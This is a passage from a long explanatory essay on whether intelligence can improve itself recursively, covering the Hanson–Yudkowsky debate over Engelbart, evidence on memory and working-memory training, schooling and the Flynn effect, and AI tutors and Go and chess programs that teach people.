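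Engelbart came nearer to it than anyone else Hanson knew of, although he never spoke of taking over the world. He saw very early that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, and he led a skilled team for many years, but the team came nowhere near displacing its rivals. Hanson thought a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He therefore didn't attribute the team's failure to a missing insight, and he doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs wouldn't face the same limit.

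Yudkowsky's answer, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", was that the return on reinvestment was far too low. Suppose that struggling with a typewriter takes only a tenth of the effort Engelbart believed it did. A text editor that he expected to make a writer 20 per cent more productive would then make her 2 per cent more productive. Most of her effort goes into finding good sentences and good arguments, which depends on parts of the brain that no text editor can improve. Inventing a better text editor is the same kind of work, so the gain there would be just as small.

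Yudkowsky compared the result to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster. Running the compiler on its own code may make it 50 per cent faster. But the faster compiler makes the same improvements as the old one, so running it on itself again doesn't speed it up any further.

A small team is also limited because it gets most of its chips, programming languages and ideas from outside. If it creates 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, becoming 50 per cent more productive raises the total by half a per cent. To raise the total by 50 per cent, it would have to become 51 times as productive. Yudkowsky also imagined a team whose first gain of 50 per cent leads to another of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together these come to about 67 per cent, a small advantage over an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

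These percentages are all illustrative. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers make an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools, and neither had data. Yudkowsky also gives little weight to Engelbart's claim that easy editing would change how people compose as well as how fast they type. But new habits can be bad, and Yudkowsky once met a science-fiction author who had gone back to the typewriter because the word processor made it too easy to keep polishing. The share of the work that tools can help with also isn't fixed. Today's AI assistants can draft arguments and write programs, which a mouse can't do.

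Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the main problem was too few small insights, a far larger community of toolmakers should succeed where one laboratory failed. If it was the part of the work done in the brain, a larger community will produce more tools, but its gains will keep dying away until someone changes the brain or automates that work.

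### A loop that runs through everyone

Some readers of the debate thought Engelbart's loop had worked after all, at the scale of society. One pointed out that engineers could not place the two billion transistors of a new processor without using existing processors. On this view, modern computing, including the internet, is the UberTool, and humanity as a whole is already going through the explosion.

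Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He wrote that the computer mouse did take over the world, but slowly, and its effects merged into ordinary economic growth. He also wrote that humanity is exploding relative to other species, but he wanted to reserve "foom" for things that go very fast relative to the people watching. One reader replied that an explosion defined this way will always seem about a dozen doublings away to anyone who is part of it.

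Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's account of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design chips. Better chips make the computers more powerful, so the engineers can run more sophisticated simulations and leave more of the next design to software. Intel has improved its own tools this way for decades. But Naam notes that its percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, and he thinks negative feedback usually restrains this sort of loop. The long decline in the productivity of chip research supports his view, because it happened even though chip designers had better computers every year.

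Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, adds that even a company like Intel contributes modestly to the world economy and depends on it entirely. If a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit what they could do. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is the same as asking whether the economy can. The economy's growth rate has risen rapidly before, but recent trends make him sceptical that this will happen again.

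François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, thinks that civilisation improves itself but that no individual mind can. In the essay MIRI replied to, he argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and science. A gifted person 10,000 years ago might have known fewer than 5,000 words and no writing, and would have had little to use her gifts on. Chollet expects civilisation to keep improving at a roughly constant pace, because whenever one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

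Chiang also concludes in his 2021 essay that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation. Multiplication is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, but he wouldn't call the person who uses them smarter, just as using a wrench instead of pliers to tighten a bolt doesn't make someone stronger.

Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, objects that world output has grown exponentially, not linearly. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but mostly blames bureaucracy. He also thinks that Chollet underrates how much brains matter. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps fifty-fold, though that number is a guess. He also gives a real example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum with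 guidance from four chess masters. If one better brain can beat thousands of ordinary ones, enhancement might achieve things that a larger community can't. But this was only one game, and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

### Does civilisation's progress count?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, would say that every intelligence explosion so far has been society-wide. They argue that each one created a new social unit of thinking and left individual brains unchanged. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to work it all out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting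 system was functionally more intelligent than he was. This is an interpretation of history, and they offer no measure of intelligence to check it against.

Civilisation meets part of the definition of a human intelligence explosion, because an economy that grows by 3 per cent every year gains more each year than it did the year before. But the definition also requires people's minds to improve, and economic output is a poor measure of that, since it also rises when there are more workers or machines. The grain accounts could have become ten times more sophisticated without making the scribe any cleverer. Treating the whole society as a mind would avoid this problem, but that is a different proposal from making people more intelligent.

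Society-wide progress would not be much of an alternative to an AI-led takeoff either, because improvements that help all researchers also help AI developers. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and most of the minds in it to be non-biological. They want humans to keep a role in the institutions that govern it. Even so, the AI side would probably grow fastest.

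People keep part of the ability that some tools give them, even when the tools are gone. Someone who has learned long multiplication with Arabic numerals can still do a good deal of it in her head. Engelbart included this in his system under training, but nobody seems to have tested how well his staff could think after a month away from their computers.

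## How far can people raise their own ability by learning and practice?

Practice can greatly improve a single mental skill. The best-known case is Steve Faloon, a student at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. At first he could repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which he wrote with the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson recalls that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as he and Chase could have hoped for.

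In each session a researcher read out digits at one a second and Faloon repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got it right and one digit shorter if he got it wrong. Nobody taught him a method, but he was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to treat groups of three or four digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned digits that couldn't be a running time into an age or a date, so 893 became 89.3, the age of a very old man. Psychologists call it chunking when a person replaces several items with one that is already in long-term memory.

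Chunking alone couldn't have taken Faloon to 79 digits. Chase and Ericsson point out in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (1979) that someone who can hold seven items and packs four digits into each should reach only 28 digits. Faloon also needed a way to keep the chunks in order, so he decided in advance how he would divide up each list. When he got stuck at around 18 digits, he began sorting his chunks into larger groups, with two chunks of four digits followed by two chunks of three. When he got stuck again later, he added another level of grouping. Another volunteer invented her own codes, such as remembering 9365342 as 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965, but she never planned her groups in advance. She stopped improving at about 18 digits and eventually quit.

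Three months into the training, the researchers gave Faloon consonants instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six. He couldn't turn letters into running times as he did with digits. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory hadn't grown and that he was still handling only three or four units at a time. They tested one person in one session, when he was still well short of his final span. But Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, also found little evidence in earlier studies that long practice increases the capacity of short-term memory for words and numbers.

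Faloon's improvement built on itself in one way, because each level of grouping gave him a base for the next. Chase and Ericsson also taught his system to another runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where Faloon had been at the same point. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme that trained two people with average memories on strings of 80 to 90 digits, using historical dates, concrete nouns and imagined locations. But all this progress was within one task, and being able to remember 79 digits wouldn't help Faloon much in inventing a memory system for letters.

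Geoff Anders's *Intelligence Amplification Map* (2021) reports a 2011 survey of 46 methods for raising intelligence more generally. The survey team thought researchers might start a feedback loop by making themselves smarter, and wanted to see whether any method was promising enough to investigate further. Only four methods, all memory techniques, including chunking, seemed likely to have notable effects. Anders acknowledges that the survey was shallow and that the team tested few of the methods. Still, it's discouraging that the most promising candidates were techniques like Faloon's.

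### Can people train the memory itself?

Faloon's training gave him plenty of time to invent tricks. A task that left less room for tricks might strengthen the underlying ability instead. Such training usually targets working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, such as a carried digit in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory tend to do better on intelligence tests. If better working memory causes the higher scores, training it should raise intelligence.

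Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that practising a memory game raised fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. Their volunteers played dual n-back, in which squares light up one by one on a three-by-three grid while a voice reads out letters. When n is 3, the player presses one key if the square is the same as three steps earlier, and another key if the letter is. The game gets harder as the player improves.

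*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a study in which Jaeggi and colleagues had volunteers train for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, at about 25 minutes a day. The volunteers then did better on tests of fluid intelligence than people who hadn't trained, and training accounted for 7 per cent of the variance in scores. Those who trained longer gained more, and even the longest course took only about eight hours. An intelligence explosion through learning would need this kind of far transfer from training to fluid intelligence.

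The result has not replicated well. In one attempt to reproduce it, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, one group of young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, a second practised tracking moving objects, and a third did no training. Both trained groups improved substantially at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months, but neither improved on any other test, including those of intelligence and working memory.

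People who have spent weeks on a training programme may expect to do better on the final test and try harder, so comparing them with people who did nothing can exaggerate the benefit of training. A fairer comparison uses a treated control group, which does some other demanding activity. Melby-Lervag, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. They found no convincing evidence that people given working-memory training did better than treated controls on reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic. Studies with larger gains in working memory also didn't have larger gains in these other abilities, which is hard to explain if better working memory makes people more intelligent.

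Their averages weren't exactly zero. The table includes their figures for adults' nonverbal reasoning, as reported in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*. It also includes results from a newer meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which separated training on span tasks, where people hold a list and repeat it, from training on updating tasks such as n-back, where the list keeps changing.

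| What researchers compared | Gain in SDs | Same gain on an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training on span or updating, tested on the other (Fu and colleagues) | 0.146 | 2.2 points |
| Updating training, tested on abilities other than working memory (Fu and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1.8 points |
| Span training, tested on abilities other than working memory (Fu and colleagues) | 0.008 | 0.1 points |
| Adults' nonverbal reasoning, against untreated controls (Melby-Lervag and colleagues) | 0.20 | 3 points |
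| Adults' nonverbal reasoning, against treated controls (Melby-Lervag and colleagues) | 0.10 | 1.5 points |

Even these small gains may be overestimates. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the five largest effects behind the adult average came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of reasoning. In four of the five, the control group got worse for no clear reason, and by more than the trained group improved. If the trained group gains 2 points and the control group loses 3, the study reports an advantage of 5 points, but 3 of those points come from the control group's decline rather than from training. Fu and colleagues required each study to have a control group, but did not require that group to be given an alternative activity. The effect of the type of control group is still disputed, and some advocates of n-back training deny that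 it explains their positive results.

A gain of 1 or 2 points might be worth having if people could increase it by training longer, as seemed likely in 2008. But when Fu and colleagues compared people who had trained for up to five hours with people who had trained longer, they found no significant difference in how much the training transferred to other working-memory tasks. The extra hours seem to add little, even on tasks fairly similar to the trained one.

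In *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (2016), Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed the studies that companies and supporters cited in favour of commercial brain-training games. They found extensive evidence that people get better at the games, less evidence that they get better at similar tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies followed all the practices the reviewers considered essential, such as using a control group that expected to improve as much as the trained group.

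### Schooling and the rise in test scores

A year of ordinary school seems to do more for IQ than brain training does. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year. The difficulty is that cleverer children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would give school credit for differences that were there already. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob relied on three kinds of study that try to avoid this:

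- **Earlier test scores:** researchers compare people who had the same score as children but went on to get different amounts of schooling. The gain is about 1 point a year.
- **Changes in the law:** when a government raises the school-leaving age, researchers compare people who were just young enough to have to stay with people who were just too old. The gain is about 2 points a year.
- **Birthday cut-offs:** children born a few days apart can start school a year apart, so researchers can compare children of nearly the same age who differ by a year of school. The gain is about 5 points a year.

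The cut-off studies mostly test children who are still at school, and the others mostly test adults decades later. So some of the 5 points may fade, or the early years of school may raise IQ more than the later ones. Even a 1-point gain that lasts into old age is impressive, though, because school wasn't designed to raise IQ.

Extra schooling falls far short of strong amplification. If each extra year added 5 IQ points, an average person would need 21 more years of school to reach 7 SDs above the mean. At 1 point a year, it would take 105 years. Both figures assume that later years would add as much as the first, which is unlikely.

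School makes later learning faster, at least at the start. A child who learns to read can learn almost every other subject more quickly, including from people she will never meet. Arithmetic similarly helps her learn science. These are probably the best examples of learning that speeds up further learning, but an adult who reads fluently has already had most of the benefit.

It's also unclear whether school raises general intelligence or a collection of particular skills. In a 2015 study, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary used test scores from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took others at around 70. In the model that best fitted the data, extra schooling directly affected scores on some of the individual tests but had no effect on *g*, the factor common to all of them. If that is right, the effect of a year of school is more like near transfer across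 many skills than a general gain in intelligence. Those skills would still be useful, but to contribute to an intelligence explosion they would have to include whatever research on improving minds requires.

There is a similar dispute about the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, found that American children's scores rose between 1947 and 2002 by about 24 points on questions about how two things are alike, but by only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a child in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child would say that both are mammals, which is the answer that earns points. Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, not that their grandparents had been stupid.

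Scores have risen a great deal on matrix tests, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. These tests are among the better measures of general intelligence (*g*), so the rise is evidence that general intelligence increased. But Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) checked five sets of data and found that a rise in the abilities that different tests have in common couldn't fully explain the gains. Some of the gains must have come from changes that affected particular tests, such as greater familiarity with that kind of puzzle. Both general intelligence and specific skills seem to have improved, with specific skills accounting for a large part of the gains.

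In some rich countries, scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied the scores of Norwegian men tested for military service. Scores rose until the men born around 1975 and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, who have the same parents, which rules out explanations such as less intelligent families having more children. Something about how people grew up raised the scores and then lowered them, without anyone directing either change.

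### Does learning to learn speed up later learning?

Teaching people how to learn seems more promising than teaching them any one subject, because they can use it on everything they study afterwards. To drive an intelligence explosion, it would also have to help them find and master better ways to learn.

Self-testing is one of the most reliable learning techniques. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students study a short passage and then either study it again or write down what they could remember. After five minutes, the students who had studied it twice did slightly better, recalling 81 per cent against 75 per cent. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled a third more than the others, 56 per cent against 42 per cent, for the same time spent. Spacing the tests over days or weeks also helps, and free flashcard software can schedule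 them.

A gain of a third is large for a technique that anyone can learn in an afternoon, but it applies only to remembering. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her working time committing things to memory. If self-testing lets her do this in three-quarters of the time, she saves a twentieth of her week and gets about 5 per cent more done. Using self-testing to memorise everything known about memory won't make self-testing work any better. Similarly, Yudkowsky's compiler gains nothing more from a second run on its own code.

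The knowledge a learner remembers may speed up her later learning more than the technique does, but mostly within the same subject, and she still has to relearn what she forgets.

Metacognitive training is broader. It teaches students to plan a task, notice when they have stopped understanding, and check their work against the plan. Hester de Boer and colleagues (2018) combined studies that tested students again some time after the lessons ended. The average benefit was 0.5 SDs immediately after the lessons and 0.63 SDs at the later test, whereas most educational gains shrink once lessons stop. The benefit may have grown because students used the method to learn more in the meantime, which a self-improvement loop would require. However, the increase was modest, and the studies tested performance in school subjects, not whether students became quicker to pick up the next learning method.

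Rationality training tries to improve judgment directly, by teaching people about common errors and how to avoid them. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments paid for by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political events. Some of them received less than an hour of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones in each of four years. That is a very good result for so little training, and forecasting is closer than an n-back game to the kind of judgment that research depends on.

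Forecasting has an unusual advantage, though, because forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. A forecaster who was overconfident in March may find out in June. A researcher who wonders whether she chose the right approach to a deep problem may wait ten years, and even then she might not know whether the approach was bad or she was unlucky. We should therefore expect training in judgment to work worst on the slow, uncertain research that an intelligence explosion would rely on.

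All these results come from a single round of improvement. To measure how much one improvement speeds up the next, researchers would have to teach a learning method to one of two groups, then have both groups master a second, unrelated method. If the trained group mastered it faster, the researchers could try a third method and see whether the advantage grew. Such an experiment might take a year or two and would cost far less than a brain implant. It would also be one of the few direct tests of whether people who have improved their ability to learn can use it to improve that ability further.

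### Could exceptional people build themselves better minds?

Most of these studies used ordinary students and volunteers, but the people who matter most might be very unusual. One participant in an online discussion about amplifying human intelligence suggested that a sufficiently able person could repeatedly rebuild her own habits of thought. She would begin by finding a better way to describe what happens in her mind when she solves a problem. With practice, she would come to use this description almost without effort, so she would notice more of what she was doing, including where the description was wrong. She would then improve it and start again. As she got better at reviewing her thinking, she could apply the skill to the reviewing itself.

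The participant guessed that this would start to work well at about 6.3 standard deviations above average, on a scale that includes drive and good sense as well as IQ. If that scale followed a bell curve, about one person alive today would reach that level. This makes the idea almost impossible to test, and the participant knew of nobody who had done it. If a weaker version worked for people who are merely very clever, we would expect some of them to pull steadily further ahead of equally clever colleagues throughout their lives, but it would be hard to tell this apart from the effects of experience or luck.

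Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, agreed that something like this happens but doubted that the effect is strong. He replied that a person still has one skull and one stream of attention, and finds it hard to reprogram herself. Whatever she does achieve is also hard to pass on, for reasons given in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. It calls methods of thinking "mental software", but thinking is invisible and poorly understood, so people can't inspect a method, copy it exactly or find the fault when it fails. A method may also depend on circumstances its inventor never noticed, and so work for her but not for her students.

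This objection is persuasive for some skills and much less so for others. Faloon's method was mental software, and another runner learned it in 75 hours. But Faloon could explain what he was doing, and he found out within seconds whether it had worked. Mathematical proof, one of the overview's own examples of mental software, has spread to millions of people, partly because others can check a written proof. Methods for choosing a research problem, or for noticing that a whole line of thought is mistaken, are harder to explain, and it takes longer to find out whether they worked. Scientists who learn them mostly do so by working beside someone who is good at them, and some may never learn them.

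Even the methods that do spread take each person a long time to learn. Calculus took centuries to develop, and a good student can now learn it in a year, but every new student still has to do that year of work. A teacher who could follow each student's reasoning closely might shorten the time, which is one of the hopes for AI tutors.

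## Can a machine teach people to think better?

Falk Lieder, Frederick Callaway, Tom Griffiths and colleagues have built a "cognitive tutor", software that follows a learner's planning step by step and corrects it as she goes. So far it works only on simple planning problems, but it is meant to enhance the learner's own ability, so that she still plans better after she has switched it off.

To correct someone's thinking, the software needs a standard of good thinking. Lieder's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond bounded rationality*, proposes resource rationality, which means making the best possible use of a mind's limited time and computing power. This is a better standard than working out the exact value of every option, which nobody has time to do. A strategy's score is the expected value of the choice it leads to, minus the value of the time and computing power it uses. Suppose a shopper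 can save $3 on a kettle by comparing shops for an hour, or $2 by comparing them for five minutes. If her time is worth $12 an hour, the long search leaves her $9 worse off and the short one leaves her $1 better off. For a mortgage, where much more money is at stake, the long search would probably score higher.

The dissertation estimates that people's decisions are on average at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could be, so better strategies could make them at least 14 per cent more resource-rational. But once someone uses the best strategy for her brain and her problem, a tutor has nothing left to teach her about that problem, and she can improve further only with a better brain or better tools.

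### Turning thoughts into clicks

A tutor can't see what a learner is thinking, so Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, designed a game in which people plan by clicking a mouse. Players steer a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves. Each place on the web adds or subtracts play money, and before setting off, players can pay $1 per place to reveal the amount there. Each click represents a thought about what would happen at that place, and the fee represents the effort of thinking. The first move wins or loses $2 or $4, the second $4 or $8, and the third $24 or $48.

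The software treats planning as a series of choices about what to think about next. For each state of the player's knowledge, b, and each step she could take, c, it calculates Q(b, c), which is how much she can expect to gain if she takes that step and plans perfectly afterwards. A step is either another click or the decision to stop planning and move. The calculation starts with the states in which nothing remains to be found out and works backwards. The cost of a mistake is then:

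loss(b, c) = (highest Q available in b) − Q(b, c)

Suppose a player has found a final place worth $24, and only one other final place is still hidden. There is a one-in-four chance that it is worth $48, which is $24 more, so looking is worth about $6 and costs $1. If she stops planning now, she loses about $5 on average. If she instead clicks on an unimportant place near the centre, she wastes only $1, because she can still look at the final place afterwards.

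The best strategy was to look at the final places first. If one is worth $48, the player should go straight there without checking anything on the way. If she has seen them all and one is best, she should choose it. If there is a tie, she should work backwards until one route is clearly best.

After a bad click, the tutor highlights the places she should have looked at and freezes the game for a few seconds, or longer if the loss was greater. If she sets off without any planning, the game freezes for 42 seconds. Callaway and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback because it responds to how she decided as well as what she decided. They compared it with feedback such as "You should have gone left," which responds only to the move. Feedback on the move alone can penalise someone who sensibly stopped looking when she found $48, just because another route was worth $4 more.

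### Does the lesson last and carry over?

Players practised on ten problems and then solved new ones without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a route at random, and 100 is the score for the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | Practice only | Gain from planning feedback over practice only, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
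| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Harder game with five moves | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Harder game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Another game, where every move matters equally (with its own tutor) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

These are large gains for ten practice problems, and it's encouraging that players still remembered the lesson after a night's sleep. In the first game, the whole difference in scores was due to how often players began by looking at a final place. Those who had used the tutor did so 98 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who had only practised.

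The road trip is the most important test, because it looked nothing like the game. Players had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport, and could look up hotel prices one city at a time. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it was again best to check the end of the route first. But players who had used the tutor did this on only 46 per cent of trips, and they didn't do significantly better than players who had received feedback on their moves.

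Even this small gain came with a lot of help. Before the test, the researchers told everyone that the game was a metaphor for life and asked them to describe how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Callaway and colleagues think the result is probably an upper bound on what to expect in real life. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy where it wasn't especially effective. They seem to have learned a useful habit without learning when to use it, which someone trying to improve their own mind would need to know.

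The clicks are also an imperfect record of thought. A player can plan in her head without clicking, and the tutor can't correct planning that the clicks don't record. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* adds that observing people in this way might change how they decide.

### Written instructions in place of training

If training rarely carries over to new tasks, another option is to give people the strategy while they make the decision. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) automatically translated the strategies that the software had discovered into plain English.

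Their earlier version produced a flowchart. The user had to think of a possible next step and then follow the chart to find out whether it was a good one, which was tedious. The new version lists the steps in order. People found the list easier to follow, and it significantly improved their decisions when they planned a road trip or chose a mortgage. In the mortgage task, the loans' interest rates changed over time, so someone who looked only at the first few years could easily choose badly.

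An aid like this is augmentation, at least until the user knows the instructions by heart. She might well remember a short list after a few uses, but the experiments didn't test this. In one of Callaway's experiments, telling people the better step during training didn't help them on the later test unless the tutor also imposed the delays.

In both methods, a researcher must first describe the problem to the software, including the possible actions, what each might be worth and how much effort it takes to find out. This is easy for a game and feasible for a mortgage. Each new kind of problem takes more work, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Intelligent Cognitive Tutors* lists separate projects on distraction, cognitive decline and the habit of overvaluing immediate rewards. A scientist looking for ways to improve the brain doesn't know all her options or what they are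 worth, so nobody can yet describe her problem this way.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

A machine doesn't need a description of good thinking to teach people a task it already does better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Strong programs became available to other players over the next year or so.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each move. A move's score is 100 minus the percentage points it gives up compared with KataGo's choice. For example, if KataGo's choice would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives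 52 per cent, the move scores 97. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records. After 2016, that move came earlier in the game. New moves also became less risky. Before then, a new move typically scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one, but afterwards the difference was about 0.1.

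Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that players improved even on the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 per cent of the total. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. They had probably learned something about how to judge a position. Since they don't consult a program during a tournament game, this looks like enhancement and not just augmentation.

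The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed, but the timing makes the programs the most likely cause. After six decades of little improvement, better teaching apparently raised the standard of an entire profession in a few years. But Go has exact rules, complete records and a clear winner in every game, and nothing in the study suggests that the players got better at anything else.

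### Extracting a concept from a chess program

Go players had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find the ideas inside a program and teach them directly. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Inside the program, each chess position becomes a long list of numbers, more than 16,000 of them in one of the layers the researchers studied. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a pattern in those numbers, and looked for new ones as follows:

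1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that matters there is probably one the program learned late.
2. They recorded the numbers as AlphaZero looked ahead along the line of play it preferred, and along a worse line that it had considered.
3. They searched for a weighted sum of the numbers that is at least as high on the preferred line as on the worse one at every move. They wanted the simplest such sum, with as many weights as possible at zero. Its weights are the candidate concept.
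4. They found other positions that fitted the same pattern, and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. If the concept was teachable, this student would improve on the positions it hadn't seen.
5. They discarded concepts that could be described just as well using patterns from human games.

Requiring that the student rarely chose the right move before being taught removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The novelty check then removed 27 per cent of those that passed the teachability tests.

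Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. All four improved, although the one with the best initial score gained very little.

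In one position a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, then brought it back to the same central square when Black drove it away with a pawn. This seemingly wasteful detour helped White because the pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. Several moves later White could give up the queen and come out ahead, whereas without that pawn move White would have been losing.

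The experiment shows that the best players in a field can still learn from a machine, which is important for any hope of strong amplification. But it had no control group, and answers counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero's. The lesson may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think players this strong would be less susceptible to that. The method also doesn't put its concepts into words, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples, which someone with less experience might not be able to do.

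### Tutors built on language models

A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, can discuss almost any school subject, so it could reach far more learners than a tutor for one game. Tutors built on language models usually give hints and ask questions instead of giving answers, because students who get answers from an ordinary chatbot can do worse once they lose access to it. Recent trials have had very different results.

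In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low report their two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online school Khan Academy, with children who were behind in maths at 18 schools in Tennessee. They also summarise a Harvard physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues. Google and the maths platform Eedi tested a model called LearnLM in British schools and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The figures for a trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone come from The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026).

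*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, tested an assistant at the University of Maryland, which had developed it for its own courses. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial in Taiwan in which all the students had the same tutor, but only half had problems chosen to suit them. The effect size for what appears to be the same trial comes from gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*. All six trials assigned the teaching at random.

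| Trial | Students | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, physics | Undergraduates | Well-designed active-learning class | Two lessons | About twice the learning gain, tested immediately |
| Britain, maths | 165 pupils | Human tutors, also by text | Tutoring session to next topic | 66.2% against 60.7% on new problems |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 pupils | Control group | Eight weeks | +0.26 SDs |
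| Taiwan, programming | About 800 pupils | Same tutor with a fixed order of problems | Five months | +0.15 SDs |
| Tennessee, maths | Pupils in 18 schools | Usual remedial lessons, some with other software | Two years | +0.06 to +0.08 SDs a year |
| Maryland, many subjects | 2,379 undergraduates | Same courses without the tutor | One semester | −0.37 SDs in grades |

Khanmigo's effect was much smaller than the average effect of human tutoring, which Oreopoulos and Low put at about 0.3 SDs. But Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs thousands. Khanmigo's effect was also close to what we would expect, based on earlier research, from Khan Academy's exercises without any AI.

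The main problem was that children hardly talked to the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore shows that access to a tutor does little for children who don't use it, but not how much they would learn if they did. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes another study in which many students also ignored the AI tutor: between 40 and 47 per cent of those left to work alone never used it.

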